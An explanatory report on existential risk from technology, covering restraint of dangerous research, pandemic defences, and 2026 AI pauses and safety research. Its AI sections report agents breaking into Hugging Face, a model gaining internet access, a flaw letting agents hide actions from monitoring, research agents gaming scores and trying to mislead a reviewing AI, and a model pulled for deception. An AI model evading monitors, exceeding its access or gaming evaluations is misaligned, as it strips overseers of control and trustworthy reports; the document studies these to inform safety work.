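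People who think the risk is high and will stay high have less reason to make very large sacrifices for the distant future, because humanity will probably not last long enough to enjoy it. The conclusion changes if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk becomes very low. If the risk falls from 20% this century to 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect a future worth 1,000*v*, counting this century, if it survives this century. Removing this century's risk is then worth 20% of that, or 200*v*, and cutting it by one percentage point is worth 10*v*, or a thousand years of delay.

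The gain is this large only if the risk falls both far and soon. If it fell only to 1% a century, the gain would be 20*v*. If it fell to 0.1%, but only after ten centuries at 20%, the gain would be about 28*v*, because humanity would probably die out before the dangerous period ended. The value of a century might also grow, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cover this. If each century were worth *v* more than the one before, removing this century's risk would be worth 5*v* even if the risk stayed at 20% in later centuries.

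There are several reasons to expect the risk to fall after a time of perils, but none is conclusive. The risk from natural disasters is probably below 0.1% a century, so the total could be very low if people learned to control the dangers they create. Settlements on other planets could survive an asteroid impact or a pandemic on Earth, but would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there. Richer societies may also spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell expect, but new inventions could keep creating dangers.

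Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the arguments for a time of perils that do not involve AI are too weak to show that reducing the risk has astronomical value. A trustworthy superintelligence could lower the risk much more, but Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI might start with the right goals and later drift away from them. If superintelligence is the best way out of the time of perils, there is reason both to spend a long time making it safe and to avoid giving it up forever.

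The time of perils matters even to someone who doubts it is real. Someone who gives it a 10% chance and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20% should value removing this century's risk at about 21*v*. Even if the risk never falls, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 83 million people alive today, about as many as die from all causes in 16 months.

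## Can dangerous technologies be slowed or given up?

The most direct way to lower the risk would be not to build the most dangerous technologies, or at least to build them more slowly. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that were too dangerous, even if that meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

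Joy thought the alternatives were worse. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Defences could be as dangerous as the weapons. For example, a nanotechnological "immune system" for the Earth might malfunction and attack the biosphere.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Developing such weapons takes enormous effort, but hostile states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to be harder to restrain, because companies were developing them for profit and the same research had both peaceful and military uses. The more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, he wrote, the harder it is to verify that nobody is doing it.

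### Would somebody else build them anyway?

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Progress would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This argument is stronger for AI than for most weapons, because companies can sell the results of each step towards superintelligence, while a half-finished biological weapon is of little use to anyone.

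Momentum can be an obstacle as well as competition. Joy points out that the Manhattan Project's physicists started work because they feared a German bomb, but carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. He thinks momentum was the most likely reason, since their first test was only weeks away.

Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but thought his remedy was too broad. In *Promise and Peril*, he argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller. A ban on whole fields would also deprive sick people of treatments and drive the research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the Foresight Institute's rule against replicators that can copy themselves in nature. He would add regulation, technical defences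 and some computer-assisted surveillance.

Kurzweil found the history of computer viruses reassuring because he thought the harm they did was less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more forcefully to replicators that could kill. They probably would, but they might not have thousands of attacks to learn from, as programmers did with viruses.

### Does society already have brakes?

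Joy complained that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that he was looking for the brakes in the wrong place. They accused him of tunnel vision, of projecting a technology's path into the future while ignoring the customers, courts, protesters and governments that would alter it.

Nuclear power was one of their examples. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Genetically modified food was another. Companies that expected easy profits met boycotts, lawsuits and new regulations. One firm earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize turned up where it was not permitted.

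These examples show that public opposition can slow a profitable technology, although farmers in the Americas still planted modified crops on a vast scale. But people can only boycott a product they know about, so public pressure would do little to stop a secret laboratory. It also doesn't necessarily slow the most dangerous technologies. Protesters did more to hold back nuclear power stations than nuclear weapons.

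Brown and Duguid's reassurance about AI no longer holds. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old. But they were right that practical molecular machines were a long way off.

### What have people managed to hold back?

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria with added genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumours might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. American officials relaxed these rules over the next few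 years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. It held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public money, and the researchers would have been among the first people infected. They also gave up little by complying, since they expected to resume the work. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause research, but much weaker evidence about whether they can give it up permanently.

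Biological weapons are a better test of that. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

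The Soviet violation went on for nearly two decades because the treaty provided no inspectors. It still has none, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Joy wanted scientists to expose forbidden work even if they suffered greatly for it. Pasechnik's defection suggests this can work without formal checks, although it came very late.

This history only partly supports Vinge. The Soviet Union did go ahead with the biological weapons that the United States had given up, but the United States does not seem to have resumed its own programme when it found out. It already had nuclear weapons, so biological ones would have added little to its power. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but still built biological ones, which suggests that a government's view of a weapon's military value matters as much as the weapon itself.

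The most recent attempt is the call not to create mirror bacteria, which immune systems and predators might fail to stop. Kate Adamala and colleagues published their warning in December 2024, and some scientists who had hoped to build such cells, including Adamala, have since stopped working towards them. In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limit should be. Mirror proteins could be useful as drugs, so few people want to ban them. A mirror ribosome would make them much cheaper to produce, but would also be a step towards making a living mirror cell.

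By December 2026, this restraint had lasted two years and nobody had reported making a mirror bacterium. That is weak evidence that the restraint works, because nobody was expected to be able to make one so soon. It will be tested more seriously if building one starts to look easy. Even then, it is more likely to hold than most restraints on technology, because a mirror bacterium would threaten its makers as much as anyone else.

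### Have AI developers slowed down?

The broadest demand for restraint came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of other people signed it. The statement did not persuade the American government. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes President Trump telling a summit in November 2026 that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

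Employees of the leading AI companies asked for less in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a pause. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist.

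The signatories thought that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, although both would be better off if neither did. Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the letter and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

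Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could make a later agreement easier to check, but they do not slow AI development by themselves.

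Some companies have stopped work for short periods. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

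OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. By then OpenAI had blocked internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its main safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

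These pauses count against the strongest reading of Vinge, because companies in fierce competition did stop. But they stopped for weeks, to fix their own problems, and decided for themselves when to restart. A pause of several years would set a company back far more, and would add little safety if its rivals carried on.

Governments have so far asked for little more. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the technology. None of these measures limits how capable an AI system may be.

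The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new dialogue between them would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The countries had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

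Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency, which said more generally that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account mentions inspections or a limit on AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over advanced chips remained unresolved and that the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

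### What makes restraint hold?

These cases suggest that restraint is most likely to hold when few producers have to agree, they can check on each other, they fear the same disaster, and the technology offers little military advantage.

The number of producers matters because one violation may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each producer independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all of them do is 77% for 5 producers, 36% for 20 and 0.6% for 100.

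Fear and verification can partly replace each other. Suppose that two developers have agreed to pause, and that keeping the agreement is worth 60 to each. A developer that secretly carries on and wins gets 100. If its rival finds out, the rival starts racing too, and each can expect 50. Racing also has a probability *x* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If *d* is the chance that the rival detects cheating, then cheating pays when

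(1 − *x*) × (100 − 50*d*) > 60

A developer that sees no danger will keep the agreement only if the chance of being caught breaking it is at least 80%. That threshold falls to 67% if the developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, as Hinton and Hubinger roughly do for AI, and to 50% if it puts the risk at 20%. At a risk of 40%, it would keep the agreement even if nobody could check. These figures assume that it trusts its rival to keep the agreement too. If it believes the rival is already racing, stopping alone would give up its share of the benefits without removing the danger. The payoffs are invented, but the example shows why a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

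Here is a rough score for AI and two kinds of biotechnology:

| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Engineered viruses | Most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, nobody can make one yet | No, many laboratories have the basic tools | Yes, for now |
| Verifiable limits | Partly, since it would be a long and unusual project | Poor, since the work resembles ordinary medicine | Partly, since large data centres are easy to find |
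| Shared fear | Strong among biologists | Strong, but scientists disagree about risky research | Growing, but divided |
| Low military value | Yes, it would endanger every country | Mostly, since a contagious disease can spread back to the attacker | No |

Military value is the biggest obstacle to slowing or giving up AI, because the same systems can find flaws in an enemy's software, plan operations and design weapons. In 1969, by contrast, the American government thought it could do without biological weapons.

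The best chance to restrain AI is probably while only a few companies can train the most advanced systems and only a few factories can make the best chips. These conditions may not last. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to roughly a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the faster rate they also cite, a factor of ten each year, it would take ten chips. A limit on large data centres would then no longer cover most of the people able to build the system.

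For biotechnology as a whole, Kurzweil's narrow approach seems more practical than Joy's. Biologists can give up mirror bacteria with little loss to medicine, but giving up genetic engineering would sacrifice treatments and vaccines that could protect people from the same dangers. A narrow limit is harder to find for AI because nobody knows exactly which step turns a useful system into one that people cannot control.

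### What would strong enforcement cost?

If voluntary limits are not enough, governments would have to enforce them. Joy accepted that under inspections, people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to his essay, calls relinquishment a fantasy and says that adding coercion would turn it into a ["frightening dystopia"].

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes the surveillance that might be needed if anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction at home. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, computers would search the recordings for signs of danger, and officers would review anything suspicious. He offers this as an extreme illustration and acknowledges that governments could abuse it.

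It would also make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people are planning an attack, and that the computers correctly classify 99.9% of people. They would flag nearly all the attackers, along with 8.3 million innocent people. Officers would have to investigate about 8,300 innocent people for every attacker they found.

Narrower limits need much less surveillance. Inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres, or the companies that sell synthetic DNA, without monitoring most people. But if better algorithms let small groups train dangerous systems on a handful of chips, enforcing a ban on AI would require surveillance closer to that in Bostrom's example.

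A body strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence would also be well placed to build it for itself. It might then become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If enforcement cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 1% but added a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, the total existential risk would rise to about 6%.

Sharing control among countries would reduce that danger, but it is hard to arrange. Joy recalls that in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks Stalin would almost certainly have refused any such plan.

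Brown and Duguid warn that exaggerating a threat can do as much damage as underestimating it, because frightened people may come to see civil liberties as a luxury. They cite the economist Thomas Malthus, whose mistaken forecast that population would outrun the food supply helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain. Making emergency powers expire unless legislators renew them would offer some protection against a similar mistake, but it would also give every new government a chance to abandon limits on dangerous technologies.

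## Can safety research and protective technology come first?

Even if nobody can reliably stop a dangerous technology, people may be able to develop protection against it first. In 2002 Bostrom called this "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

Bostrom proposed it because he expected people to break bans. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals is still useful if some people break it, but one breach of a ban on destructive nanobots could kill everyone. He therefore wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build such nanobots. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests to advance ahead of biological weapons.

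Slowing dangerous technology could require force. Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had just built the first assembler, and that destructive replicators would clearly be easier to make than a defence against them. He thought responsible countries should restrict assemblers until the defence was ready and, if persuasion and pressure failed, attack any country that refused to cooperate.

### Later versions of the idea

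Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, applied the idea to how societies govern innovation. Anders Sandberg, who worked on that paper, explains the approach further in a chapter of his own, *Differential Technology Development*. He describes three kinds of protective technology:

- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code.
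- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing what causes it. New encryption methods can protect secrets from future quantum computers, which will be able to break most of today's codes.
- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), uses low-emission energy as its main evidence that changing the order of technologies can work. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of its original price, so early buyers helped make solar power affordable for later ones. Governments could lower the price of protective equipment in the same way by buying it before a disaster.

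Protective projects also have an advantage over bans, because they don't need everyone to agree. Suppose ten funders independently judge a project, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it. If the project is harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will fund it. If it is protective, the chance that all ten will reject it is one in 10 billion. Real funders often make the same mistakes, so the true difference is smaller.

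Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political condition in his version, "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that defences should not give more power to a central authority, because governments can cause disasters too. He notes that government-funded experiments on viruses may have started the Covid pandemic, though nobody has established that they did. He argues that decentralising technology without favouring defence leaves everyone exposed to attack, and that people who try to stop progress will lose to whoever cheats.

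D/acc has attracted some investment. 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, had launched a programme for defensive start-ups. But a company that sells air-cleaning equipment is paid only by its customers, even though other people also avoid infection when those customers stay healthy. Nielsen (2024) therefore describes the problem as how to align markets and other institutions with differential technological development.

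### How can anyone tell whether a project is protective?

Inventors' predictions are a poor guide to how a technology will be used. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft.

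Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. A protective project is most promising if it acts directly on the danger, if people can agree on how to measure its success, and if it improves something that already works. It must also be reasonably safe itself. People often resist safety measures that arrive late. The American military, for example, disliked the locks on its nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros.

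Self-spreading vaccines for wild animals are hard to classify as protective or dangerous technology. Many human diseases come from animals, and nobody can inject every bat or rodent, so some researchers have proposed vaccines made from viruses that would pass from one animal to the next. The purpose is protective, and the vaccine would be cheap because it spreads by itself, but its ability to spread also makes it dangerous. Nobody could recall it after release, it might evolve, and the work could teach people how to engineer other viruses that spread.

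The best way to judge a self-spreading vaccine is to compare it with the alternatives. Sandberg suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus, or making the changes to the virus non-heritable. Health officials have already eliminated fox rabies from much of western Europe with vaccine baits, which protect only the animals that eat them. Funders should therefore support work to improve baits and similar methods first. Self-spreading vaccines would be worth considering only if these methods could not stop a very dangerous disease and researchers had a reliable way to stop the vaccine from spreading.

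### What would interrupt an engineered pandemic?

DNA synthesis screening could prevent a pandemic. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In tests published in *Science* in 2025, upgraded software flagged about 97% of the harmful sequences that seemed most likely to work. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen their orders, and the consortium estimates that they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The remaining 20% matters because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

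If someone releases a pathogen anyway, early detection gives people more time to respond. When infections double every three days, an outbreak found three weeks sooner is 128 times smaller. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in sewage from a London treatment works that serves about 4 million people, although nobody in the country had reported paralysis. Most sewage monitoring tests only for particular known germs. Finding a new one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which few places do routinely.

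Air disinfection can reduce infections before anyone has identified the germ. Far-ultraviolet lamps kill airborne microbes and seem much less harmful to skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-ultraviolet lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by more than 98%. They would help less when people stand face to face. Very few buildings have them. Filters and better ventilation also work. Doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the concentration of germs across a room.

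Protective equipment protects people wherever they go. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of test particles, but air leaks around the edges, so American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one reduces exposure by only 90%. In March 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95s in a year, and that the national stockpile held about 1% of that number. Reusable respirators would make a stockpile last much longer, because each one can be used for months.

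We can estimate how much air cleaning and masks would do together. Let *a* be the fraction of transmission that remains after air cleaning, *m* the share of people who wear masks, and *b* the fraction of germs a mask blocks in each direction. If people mix at random, these measures lower R₀, the number of people one case infects, to

*R* = R₀ × *a* × (*m*(1 − *b*)² + 1 − *m*)

An outbreak shrinks when *R* is below 1. Suppose that air cleaning halves transmission and that masks block 80% in each direction:

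| R₀ | Air cleaning only | With 60% wearing masks | With 90% wearing masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 1.02 |

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because buildings already filter their air and 60% of people take simple precautions. The table suggests that these measures could stop a moderately contagious disease but would be unlikely to stop one as contagious as measles. Even against such a disease, respirators could keep farmers, doctors and power workers alive until a vaccine was ready. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

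These measures protect people far better than they protect the biosphere. They would not save wild plants from a mirror bacterium, for example.

### What do AI safety researchers try to find out?

Alignment researchers look for ways to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and to check that it does. They can test the system's behaviour, but tests can miss rare failures. If a system passes all of 3,000 random tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If it does a million tasks a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

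Interpretability research tries to avoid that assumption by working out what the numbers inside an AI model represent, so that researchers might find a hidden goal even if the model's behaviour gave no sign of it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. This is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the objective, and the model was far less capable than a superintelligence.

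### Can AI do the safety research?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could develop alignment methods. They chose ten failures with established tests, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small AI model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

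The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several tests, which favors methods that improve results on all of them. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests but only 1% on a third, its ordinary average would be 60% and its geometric mean 20%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

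For all ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the benefits carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose an idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because only the agents could keep improving their methods.

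Another part of the study is closer to how AI companies might use such agents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent raised that version's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is good evidence that AI can help fix known, measurable problems. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the most dangerous failure may be one that nobody has a test for. A superintelligence might also behave well only in tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn. Chen and colleagues did not test whether extensive further training on other tasks would undo the improvements.

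A monitor also flagged the agents for cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, though none of these became a reported method. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed its plans. Chen and colleagues say the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, so a more determined one could be harder to catch. They also cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is most dangerous where people cannot easily tell good work from bad. Making a superintelligence safe probably involves a lot of work that is hard to judge.

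### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Putting the argument in writing lets other people look for mistakes in it. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

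OpenAI adopted a similar position after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, for a frontier model. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because it may be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Covering training is important because a model can do damage before anyone releases it, as happened in that break-in.

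Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's guidelines for reviewing training runs in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documents for a run would explain how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company confines its models and how it monitors them. Someone from another team would write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

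OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November and used several layers of protection so that one failure would not cause a disaster. If a system got past each of three independent layers one time in 100, it would get past all three one time in a million. But if one time in 1,000 it found a trick that defeated every layer at once, the total risk would be about one in 1,000. A good safety case must therefore show that the layers don't share a weakness, which will be harder if the system is better at finding weaknesses than the people checking it.

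Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, said in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he did not know whether the plan would be enough, but that fully implementing it would be a huge improvement. The plan's main weakness is that the people who can stop a run work for OpenAI and share its reasons to keep going.

### Could safety work make things worse?

Safety research can speed up AI development by making AI more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it later helped make chatbots commercially successful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that was not.

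Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, so the research sped up AI progress only a little. There is no way to test this directly. But a project can speed up both safety and capability and still be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence is 10 years away and the methods to control it are 12 years away. If a project brought superintelligence forward by one year and the safety methods forward by three, they would arrive together. A project that brought superintelligence forward by three years and the safety methods by only one would widen the gap from two years to four.

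Developers could use agents like those of Chen and colleagues to make AI either safer or more capable, because the agents improve whatever the tests measure. The agents did not need access to a more capable model's answers, which helps safety researchers but would also help other developers. Publishing new safety tests is easier to defend, since a test of whether a model lies is of little use for making it more powerful.

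Developers may also treat safety work as permission to proceed. If a new technique cuts the risk of each training run from 2% to 1%, but a company then feels safe enough to do three runs instead of one, its total risk rises from 2% to about 3%. A safety case might encourage this if its purpose is to justify a decision the company has already made.

OpenAI's record is mixed evidence on whether safety can come first. When it delayed its largest planned training run in August, it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It started the run ten days later, so either it found enough evidence quickly or its standard was not very demanding. But in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely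 to exceed its instructions. Cancelling a nearly finished product is fairly strong evidence that safety tests can stop a release, though OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

### Can safety work keep pace?

New models already fail in ways that old tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways when employees used it. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. As with the Hugging Face break-in, learning from failures works only while people can survive them.

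Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because alignment results take longer to measure. An agent can try hundreds of ideas in 30-minute experiments, but finding a failure that appears only after days of work might require many long experiments.

Few people do this research. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 or so on governance and other non-technical work. He estimated that the technical workforce was growing by about a fifth a year, which would double it to roughly 1,200 in four years. That is slow compared with the growth of AI itself. However, the estimate is more than a year old and leaves out people who do safety work as part of another job.

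Automation may make up for some of the shortage. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of Claude, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of the chips, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents would be most useful for problems with reliable tests, so people would need to spend more time creating those tests and checking the results.

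Speeding up safety work is not enough if it still falls behind. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his original proposal, because there may be only a few years left to build defences. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. He thought the owners of equipment that an AI takes over could perhaps be liable too, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability was too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use each week. This would rely on central authorities more than the rest of d/acc does, although no single body would control when the chips could run again.

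Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed tying the speed of AI development to progress on safety. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, they want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of capability. The first requirement would concern how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Altman and Brockman also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, since they think even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

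The proposal does not explain who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from the company's internal code.
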